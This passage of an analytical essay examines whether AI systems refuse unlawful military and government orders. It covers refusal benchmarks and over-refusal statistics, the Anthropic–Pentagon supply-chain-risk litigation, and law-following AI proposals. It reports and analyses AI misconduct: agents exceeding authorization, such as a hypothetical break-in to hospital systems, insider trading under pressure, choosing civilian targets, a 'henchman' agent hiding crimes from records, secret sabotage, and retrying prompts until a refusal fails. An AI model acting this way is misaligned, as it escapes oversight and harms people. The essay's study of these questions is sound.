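Every question has a lawful answer, so Johns and colleagues count any refusal as a failure. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, declining nine of the 519 questions, and 14 of the 20 models have no recorded refusals. Words such as "engage" seem to have triggered refusals in some of the other six.

Four of these studies tested GPT-4o. It carried out nearly every instruction to cheat at dice, refused nearly every request for a war crime, and correctly answered 95% of the questions on military rules. It also chose to attack civilian targets in about a third of its simulated crises. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but the results are not contradictory, because a model's behavior on one of these tests is weak evidence of its behavior on the others. Many people who would pass an exam on the law of war and refuse an obvious atrocity might also cheat on an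 expense claim, or lose their judgment in a crisis that lasted for days.

### Models that refuse too much

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) treat refusals as a defect. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which has its own military models, and argue that soldiers need answers about weapons and terrorism to do a legitimate job. American army veterans wrote 221 questions for them without using AI, choosing ones that soldiers would realistically and often ask and that a model would probably refuse.

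DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the questions, the lowest rate among the 31 public models. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1%, GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2%. Some models evaded questions without openly refusing, as MiniMax M2 did for 21.3% of them. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% when it answered immediately, but 83.3% when it reasoned first.

These rates do not describe ordinary military use, because the veterans looked for questions that models would refuse. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that other firms' models do not suit soldiers. It keeps the questions private, so the public cannot judge whether all of them were legitimate, though American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

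If the company's account is roughly right, a refusal from some of these models is almost no evidence that a request was unlawful. Suppose that one in 100 sensitive military requests is unlawful, and that a model refuses 99% of the unlawful ones and 95% of the lawful ones. When it refuses, the chance that the request was unlawful is only about 1%. If it refused just 2% of the lawful requests, that chance would be 33%, and an officer would have good reason to call a lawyer. Colleagues notice when soldiers who follow routine orders every day refuse one, but people learn to ignore a model that refuses constantly. Such a model also gives the Pentagon a respectable reason to object to suppliers' built-in refusals.

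Models can also refuse people they should help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A model that defers to rules in general favors the people with the power to make them. On the night Yoon declared martial law, lawmakers climbed a wall to get past the police and vote. A model might have refused to help an aide evade the police cordon, but it would probably have helped a police planner draw up shifts for it.

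Whoever holds a model can remove its refusals, so tests of a company's public model are weak evidence of how a copy controlled by a government or a thief would behave. To find out whether a military AI system would refuse an illegal order, an inspector has to test the copy the military uses.

### Refusing and exceeding instructions

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things that their operators had not authorized. These incidents do not show that AI would disobey a tyrant, because acting without authorization is different from refusing an unlawful order. A soldier who loots a village without permission disobeys his officer, but he does not protect the villagers as he would by refusing an order to burn their village.

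Agents that ignore limits to finish a task could make an illegitimate order more effective. Suppose the minister who wants a list of his opponents tells an agent to find their addresses using the ministry's own records. The records are incomplete, so the agent breaks into a hospital's computers to find the rest. The agent has exceeded its authority and its operators lack full control over it, but the minister now has a longer list than he would otherwise have had.

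Köbis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model managing investments traded on inside information under pressure to make a profit, though nobody had told it to. The models in Drinkall's crises also chose civilian targets without being ordered to. A test that counts only refusals misses this behavior, because the model received no request for the illegal act that it could refuse.

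Refusal protects people only if the agent is more likely to refuse an unlawful order than a lawful one. Unpredictable agents may still deter some plotters, since a general might not trust a coup to drones that sometimes ignore their instructions. But the drones would be equally unreliable when a legitimate government ordered them to hold their fire, and more testing would probably reassure the general without making the drones any more likely to refuse unlawful orders.

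It also helps if the agent refuses openly, as Anthropic wants Claude to do. An agent that secretly sabotages an order it considers illegal may be mistaken, and nobody else would know to correct the mistake. Secret sabotage also gives other people no warning that something may be wrong.

### From prompts to orders

Mavi's 322 prompts are good evidence that several models would refuse a blunt request, such as one asking how to bomb a hospital. Some commanders would be that blunt, but few illegitimate ones would state the crime. The prompts are much weaker evidence about orders that come with a legal justification or in harmless-looking pieces. The president who wanted to keep voters at home would ask for a guard rota for a substation, and the NSA's analysts received telephone numbers with an assurance that the work was legal. A model that recognizes manifestly unlawful orders perfectly could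 still help with both.

Models also have trouble telling a test from reality. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, much like soldiers who know which answer is expected in a survey about illegal orders. Mistaking reality for a test may be more dangerous. Colonel Cho says he first took the deployment to the National Assembly for a surprise drill, but he could look out of the window or telephone a colleague. A commander could tell an AI agent that a real arrest list was part of an exercise, and the agent might have no way to check.

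Most refusal rates also come from giving a model each request once or a few times, so even a rate close to 100% could be a weak barrier against someone persistent. If a model refuses a certain order 98% of the time and each attempt is independent, a commander who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one copy to comply, and the attempts may take only minutes. A 98% score on 322 prompts could also mean that the model always accepts about six of them and always refuses the rest, in which case a commander would have to find the right wording.

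Failures on these tests are more informative than successes. A model that approves a strike on a hospital when the scenario plainly describes the hospital will probably also approve one in a real operation, where the facts are less clear. A refusal shows only that the model can recognize the problem when the facts are clear.

A better test would give an agent the tools and records it would have in service, and two jobs that look alike at first. One might be to prepare a list of taxpayers owed a refund, and the other to prepare a list of legislators to detain before a vote. The tester could reveal the purpose gradually, add a lawyer's approval or a claim that the job was an exercise, and record when the agent stopped. An agent would fail if it stopped both jobs or finished both. Military officers could take the same test, which would provide the human comparison the military studies lack.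 The result would apply only to the version tested, so inspectors would have to repeat the test whenever someone retrained or compressed the model.

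## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a supplier may make a model refuse

A military customer may prefer a model that refuses nothing. In 2026 the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its work because the company would not let the department use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and won in one. The other ruled against it, holding that the government may treat a supplier as a security risk for training its model to decline tasks.

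### Two exclusions

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the government were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's approval. The department had not treated either limit as a security problem, and it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

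In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department now wanted an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything lawful, with no further limits set by the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials, in his AI strategy memo, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

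Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the exclusions in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove his objection to the weapons but would make the surveillance problem worse.

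Michael later gave two reasons for distrusting the company. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to the use.

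### The break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since designating Anthropic a risk implied that Claude was dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the military could not do without it.

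Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

In early March Hegseth signed two formal designations under different statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

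Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, a day after Hegseth had formally declared the company a risk to national security. He emailed Amodei that they were "very close" and said he had managed to take the word "unlawful" out of a clause on bulk collection of data. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the message. Removing the word was a real concession, because a ban on *unlawful* bulk collection prohibits only what the law already prohibits.

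### OpenAI's terms and Directive 3000.09

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Under the extracts it published, the department could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep its own safety filters in place and involve employees with security clearances. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei, who was not impartial about a rival's contract, dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater".

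What OpenAI's term on weapons prohibits depends on department policy. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the department last revised in January 2023, before the dispute. It requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. A drone that picks its own targets could therefore comply with both the directive and OpenAI's contract.

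The directive is also the department's own policy, so a secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. A supplier that relies on it has agreed to a limit that its customer can rewrite, whereas Anthropic's exclusions would have stayed in force until Anthropic agreed to drop them. Still, the directive can make officials ask whether a weapon works before they field it. That partly answers Amodei's worry about reliability, though it does little to stop someone from misusing a reliable weapon.

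### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She agreed that the department could choose another AI supplier whenever it liked, but objected to the government also punishing Anthropic.

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this definition covers covert acts, not a company's open argument over contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

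Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, see what users type or shut it down. The department also tests each new version before approving it. The government then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly altered. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try that, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the department and criticized it in public.

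She therefore also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Michael had written in his assessment that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked its ideology when they announced the bans. The breadth of Hegseth's announcement strongly supports her finding. It would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails, and a fear that Claude might fail in combat cannot explain that. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose that restriction.

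Lin's findings also show that Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract and did little to physically block prohibited uses. A monitoring tool on the government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to search the messages of a million Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody told the company. Claude's training might have led it to refuse, but that safeguard is separate from the contractual promise, which was the subject of most of the negotiation.

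### What "manipulate" covers

The challenge to the other designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war. On 25 September it ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

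Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Katsas gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning. Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes his definition as to "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble.

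This let the majority accept Lin's reading of section 3252 and still rule the other way. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, but section 4713 does not.

The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could control Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In the best-documented case, from 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Lin had found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix this, with no sign of bad faith.

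The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. The National Law Review reports that the majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term. This conflicts with Lin's finding about motive, but the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure. Refusing the customer's terms is a believable reason for removing a product from the customer's own systems, but a much less believable one for the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

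Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had been the judge most sympathetic to the government at the hearing over Senator Mark Kelly's punishment, but Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that in this case she said she could find no evidence of maliciousness. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of that kind. Similarly, if a library forbids readers to steal, deface or otherwise alter its books, a reader who flattens a creased page has literally altered a book, but nobody would say he had broken the rule. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

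Her reading seems better. If "manipulate" means to arrange or control, it already includes sabotage and every other act on the list, and Congress had no reason to name them separately. The majority has a fair reply in the phrase "any person", since Congress could have repeated "adversary" from the older law and did not. But that phrase describes who may pose the risk and doesn't settle what they must do to pose it. The National Law Review adds that an ordinary software company might now qualify as a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

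On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by late November.

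### What remains of a trained refusal

The D.C. Circuit allowed the department to exclude a model that refuses, but did not make it illegal to build one. A secretary who wanted a model to decline unlawful orders could still buy it. However, developers shape everything a model does through training, and all the leading public models decline some requests. On the majority's reading, they could all count as manipulated, so a supplier depends on the secretary choosing not to exclude its model.

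Suppliers could build a drone whose software will not fire on people who have surrendered. An order to fire on them would be manifestly unlawful, and an all-lawful-uses clause would not permit it, so the supplier could say that the refusal takes away nothing the department has paid for. That argument is harder to make when the software classifies people as surrendering but the commander believes they are faking. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized and necessary". A secretary who trusts his commanders more than the software could call the refusal a supply-chain risk, and a court following this ruling would probably defer to him.

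The ruling could also discourage refusals that nobody has asked a supplier to remove. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It could survive that loss, and the majority noted that its reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. A company with 40 employees and one military customer would probably not risk such measures.

### Who should decide

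Hegseth called the two exclusions an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. Apart from the insults that came with it, his argument is serious. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. If his judgment about surveillance may limit the military, then an executive who thinks the United States should not defend Taiwan may also limit it, by training a model to refuse any planning for that defense.

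Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. If a missile is four minutes from a ship, the crew can't wait for a supplier's executive to give permission. A model that refuses unexpectedly may be worse than no model, because the crew has planned around it and has nothing else ready. The department can reasonably refuse to buy software with these risks. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for the excluded purposes anyway. If so, it objected to needing a supplier's permission at all.

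Anthropic's best reply is that the executive is the first judge of what is lawful, and sometimes the only one for years. The telephone companies that helped with Stellar Wind had to rely on the government's assurance that it was lawful, and the bulk collection of calling records that Snowden exposed went on for years before an appeals court ruled against it. To refuse either program, a company that had signed an all-lawful-uses clause would have had to claim that it understood the law better than the Justice Department did, without seeing the department's reasoning.

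A specific exclusion avoids this problem. Suppose an agency buys location records from data brokers, which may be legal, and asks a model to list everyone who has attended a protest and a union meeting in the past year. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the supplier would have to show that the purchase or the search broke a law, while under a ban on mass surveillance of Americans it would only have to show what the agency did.

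Suppliers also often limit the use of their products. A company that sells the Army a tire rated for 70 miles per hour does not usurp civilian control by refusing to guarantee it at 120. Amodei's point about autonomous weapons was partly of this kind. The comparison fails if the supplier forbids the Army to drive at 120 even at its own risk, which is roughly what Anthropic's contract did.

The government is right that a supplier should not decide during an operation whether a particular strike goes ahead. If Anthropic's leaders really proposed handling exceptions by phone, that was a poor idea. But Anthropic is right that a supplier may publish a short list of prohibited uses before signing a contract, because elected officials remain free to buy elsewhere or to legislate. Congress could settle the matter by banning those uses itself or by requiring suppliers to allow them. Until it does,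 the government's argument from democracy mostly supports one official's reading of laws that Congress wrote before such models existed.

The department's professional needs also seem less clear-cut than Hegseth suggested. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### A company and a soldier

Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's request, which is how a soldier might explain a refusal. Both withhold work that someone in power wants and may be penalized for it. But the legal comparison is weak. Lieutenant Nimrod Lampert refused an order to shoot villagers, which was unlawful on its face. Anthropic refused in advance to permit two categories of use, which might include some lawful uses, and nobody had ordered it to do anything criminal. A soldier who announced that he would never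 take part in autonomous warfare, lawful or not, could expect a court-martial.

The company is closer to a civilian who will enlist only on certain conditions, because either side may decline. Lin could therefore hold that the department was free to drop Anthropic and still rule that it had acted illegally. The First Amendment protected what the company said about its refusal but gave it no right to keep the contract.

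A soldier usually sees more of what he is refusing than a supplier does. Lampert knew who would be coming home to the village. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, so it could object only to kinds of use, and only in advance. It therefore had to rely on the wording of its limits to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

No soldier can decide for the rest of an army, but a few executives decide for every copy of a model. If their judgment is good, this is a stronger check than soldiers each deciding for themselves. But a president has to win over or frighten only those few people, and can use a contract worth billions to do it. The executives may also refuse for commercial reasons or to protect the company's reputation, though soldiers have mixed motives too.

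Anthropic's refusal mostly failed because the department could replace the company. OpenAI had an agreement the same day, and by May eight companies had agreements for classified networks. But Trump and Hegseth allowed six months to phase Claude out, and news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model. If the leading suppliers had all insisted on the same two exclusions, the department would have had to accept them, use weaker models or compel a supplier. Singh's account of coups applies here in a milder form, because each company had more reason to give in once it expected its rivals to.

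### The employees

Employees of the companies that signed can refuse too, and there are many more of them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies, including Palantir, continued the work. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

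The protests of 2026 achieved less. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. 38 people from major AI companies told Lin's court that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from openly debating AI's risks. In the spring, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google would not know how the military used its models on secret networks and could not stop harmful uses. Google nevertheless became one of the eight companies that reached agreements with the department.

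Their argument fits what Lin found about Claude. Once a model is on a classified network, the engineers who built it are much like the Oak Ridge workers who ran the uranium plants without being told what they were making. They can resign, but they will probably have to decide without knowing whether anyone has misused their work. Refusing would have more effect before the company delivers the model or when the department needs the next version, but only if so many engineers refuse together that the company cannot easily replace them.

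## Proposals for AI that refuses illegal orders

A supplier that builds refusals into its models can lose the Pentagon as a customer, as Anthropic did. Congress could change that by requiring the government to use only AI that refuses illegal orders, which would take the choice away from both the supplier and the defense secretary. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (Fordham Law Review, 2025), argues for such a requirement. A law-following agent would work loyally for the person or institution that instructs it, but would refuse to break the law on their behalf.

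### The agent and the henchman

An AI henchman is equally loyal but treats the law as a set of risks to its principal. It avoids most crimes because they could get the principal into trouble, but it commits a crime when the benefit to the principal outweighs the likely punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to Judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who cares about the law only because of what the courts might do to him. A law-following agent would act like someone who accepts the law as an obligation, whether or not it has a mind that can accept obligations.

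The two might behave identically on an ordinary day. They would differ most when the principal has little to fear from the law, for example because he is immune from prosecution or appoints the prosecutors. A henchman would also be a safer accomplice than a person, because it has no reason to testify against its principal for a lighter sentence and someone can erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from its principal so he could truthfully say he knew nothing.

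O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to show why government should come first. A warden wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner, so he forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the man's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has no warden to sue. The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and some states are immune from suit, which leaves him with no remedy.

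O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan take no firm position on whether the law should forbid private companies to use AI agents that would follow illegal orders, because companies are easier to sue than the government. They insist on law-following agents for government surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons, but would probably exempt work such as designing leaflets for national parks. The government already screens people in a similar way, since those with felony convictions generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces.

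An AI agent cannot break a law that does not apply to it, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have legal protections but few obligations. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent's ability to read a statute and change its behavior in response is enough to justify giving it duties.

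At a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, some scholars objected that giving AI agents legal duties could deflect attention from the companies that build them. Others thought duties without any rights would be unworkable, because an accused agent might need a lawyer and an appeal for its hearing to be fair. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) concede in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that agents may need a few rights. But such duties seem to depend less on putting machines on trial than this debate suggests. A building code sets standards for staircases, and inspectors enforce them against the builder. A legislature could likewise define what an agent must refuse to do and penalize the agency that deploys one that fails to refuse.

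### Which laws, and who interprets them

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to give priority to constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They don't want agents to follow every law perfectly and would let them take some legal risks, because people are often unsure what a law requires and some rules work tolerably only because nobody enforces them to the letter. Scholars at the workshop gave the example of European privacy law, parts of which could become far more burdensome if software enforced them everywhere.

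The list could still go well beyond what soldiers must refuse. Judge Halevi's black flag test does not cover illegality that only legal scholars can see, but an AI agent could read the emergency regulations as well as any scholar. Before anyone mentioned shooting, it could have refused to enforce Colonel Shadmi's curfew because the Military Governor had not authorized it.

An agent that looks for subtle illegality will meet many doubtful cases. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach an eccentric conclusion, and thousands of copies may act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction must leave out some facts that affect real verdicts, such as the chance of bribing a judge, hiding the evidence or getting a pardon. Federal judges do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would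 decide a question of state law.

Predicting how courts would rule works badly for rules that courts never apply. American judges have refused to decide whether particular military deployments were legal, so an AI agent asked to plan one might have no ruling to extrapolate from. It could predict how a court would rule if forced to decide, but that is much more speculative.

The method would also give judges a new kind of power. If one trial judge's decision could change what every government agent did, presidents and companies would have strong reasons to seek out a friendly judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

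One proposal is to require proof that an AI agent will refuse illegal orders before the government deploys it, because suing the government afterwards is so difficult. An agency could use an agent only if it reached a minimum score on a test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress make this a condition of the money for buying agents. Courts could also cancel regulatory decisions that came from an "AI henchman", an agent that would obey illegal orders. AI models may be quickly gaining the legal skill to pass such a test. According to the workshop's report, OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022. However, an official who gives an illegal order may not tell the agent the facts it needs to judge the order, as an exam question would.

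### Files on judges

Suppose a president's aide tells an agent at the Justice Department to compile a file on each of 40 federal judges who have ruled against the administration. The aide wants each file to include the judge's past decisions, investments, tax returns, private messages, group memberships and children's home addresses.

The agent first separates the order into parts, because some of it is plainly legal. Court decisions are public, and government lawyers study judges' records before important cases. Federal judges must disclose their investments, so the agent can collect those disclosures too.

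The private messages are also a clear case. The agent refuses because nobody suspects the judges of a crime and no court has issued a warrant. Tax returns are confidential, but federal law makes an exception for a written request that the president signs personally, naming the taxpayer and giving a reason. The president must also report such requests to a congressional committee. The aide has no such request, so the agent tells him what he would need. The aide may then drop the idea, since the president might not want to sign.

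The memberships and addresses are harder to decide. The Privacy Act generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their freedom of speech and association, with exceptions that include authorized law enforcement. The US Marshals, who protect federal judges, have a good reason to know where the judges' families live. So the agent asks what the file is for, and the aide says a security review. But the aide doesn't work for the Marshals, and his list includes only judges who ruled against the president. If he means to frighten them, he may be planning a federal crime. The agent can't be certain, so it considers how a court would probably see these facts, consults a human lawyer if one is available, declines that part of the order, and explains why.

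An AI henchman would first consider whether anyone could catch the aide. It might open the tax returns through an account with legitimate access and leave the source out of the file. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan describe a similar danger at the tax agency, where henchmen could select the president's opponents for audits without leaving any record that they did so deliberately.

The law-following agent has still given the aide a file of 40 judges' decisions and investments, which is legal to compile and could be useful for a smear campaign. A clerk who saw the list of names might have refused to work on it at all. An agent that checks only for illegality may have no grounds to refuse to compile the public parts, even if it has a good idea of what the aide intends.

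### Robots and commanders

Military researchers considered machines that refuse orders before language models could process laws. In the 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. In 2021 the legal scholars Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard asked whether a robot should refuse a human commander's unlawful order. They linked the question to the duty to take precautions, which requires attackers to do what is feasible to check that a target is lawful. That link strengthens the case for refusal when the robot can see more than the commander. If its camera shows children in a building that he believes is empty, a system that lets him ignore its refusal seems hard to reconcile with his duty to check.

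In 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an argument that no army would accept a machine that refuses illegal orders. A weapon that wrongly refuses to fire can get the soldiers who depend on it killed, and an enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could imitate it, for example by pretending to surrender. The law is also vague on questions the machine would have to answer, such as when a civilian counts as taking a direct part in fighting. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that states often regard this question as "undefined and largely undefinable".

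This objection is strong against a machine that overrules commanders on close questions, such as whether an attack will do disproportionate harm. It is much weaker against a machine that refuses only manifestly unlawful orders. Armies already keep lists of hospitals and other sites that their forces may not strike, and software that enforced such a list would block little that a law-abiding commander wants to do. The objection is weakest for orders directed at the army's own government, because a drone that refused to blockade its own country's parliament would not thereby lose a battle against a foreign enemy.

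In a constitutional crisis, even constitutional lawyers may be unsure whether some orders are lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI development, that military AI could take no part in such crises and leave them to human troops. This would keep AI from determining the outcome, provided the army still has enough human troops.

### What developers tell their models

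Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by asking whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person accountable, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to support checks and balances even where no law requires them, since laws can change or fail to anticipate what AI makes possible. By this standard, Claude might well have refused to compile even the legal parts of the file on the judges.

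OpenAI's Model Spec has relied more on the law. The February 2025 version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, tells models to "comply with applicable laws" and not to take illegal actions themselves. A later 2025 version added that nobody should use OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

These documents give much less assurance about the models that governments use. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. It has built models specifically for government customers, and nothing in the constitution guarantees that those models follow all of it. OpenAI says its added principles apply to all deployments, but outsiders can't check how a model behaves on a classified network. Both documents also describe the company's aims, and a model may not behave as intended.

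### Legal opinions and unjust laws

The aide might return with a memo in which the Justice Department's lawyers approve the whole file. In the American executive branch, the president has the final word on what the law means, subject to the courts, and he usually leaves this to the attorney general and the Office of Legal Counsel. If agents had to accept that office's opinions, a president could get around their refusals with one compliant lawyer. But if Congress let them reject the opinions, a court might find that it had intruded on the president's authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think this constitutional objection has good replies, but they want the argument to be airtight because the current Supreme Court favors broad claims of executive power.

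A reasonable compromise is for the agent to treat a legal opinion as an argument to check. An agent that read John Yoo's opinion on Stellar Wind would have had a good chance of noticing the omission that Patrick Philbin found. But the NSA's staff never saw that opinion. An agent can't check an opinion it isn't allowed to read, so it should give such an opinion no weight. This rule would sometimes delay lawful secret work, but usually not for long, because showing a text to a machine on a secure network adds little risk of a leak.

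Another objection is that an agent that follows the law will also follow bad laws. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. Many communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. An agent might have recognized that the vote was invalid, but if it didn't, it would have treated the cabinet's decrees as law.

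*Blind Refusal* found that current models defer heavily to rules. The researchers had an AI model write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. In most of them the rule was plainly unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone with no right to do so, and in the rest it was sound. They put the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases with defective rules and 4.2% of those with sound ones. Some of the other answers were sympathetic but gave the user nothing to act on.

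Many of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get around a security system. Even with those requests excluded, the models refused 59.6% of the time. They helped most often when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, in 32.9% of such cases. An AI judge found that they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in more than half of the cases with defective rules, but human reviewers thought the judge counted such discussions too generously. Grok 4 helped the most, in 58% of cases with defective rules, but it also helped people break sound rules in a third of cases.

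In the experiment, ordinary users wanted to escape a rule, so it can't show what an agent would do if a usurper ordered it to enforce one. But it suggests that a model can recognize that a rule is illegitimate and still go along with it. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that law should not be an agent's only constraint and that some legal acts are immoral. They prefer to start from law because it has recognized sources and courts to settle disputes, which ethics lacks.

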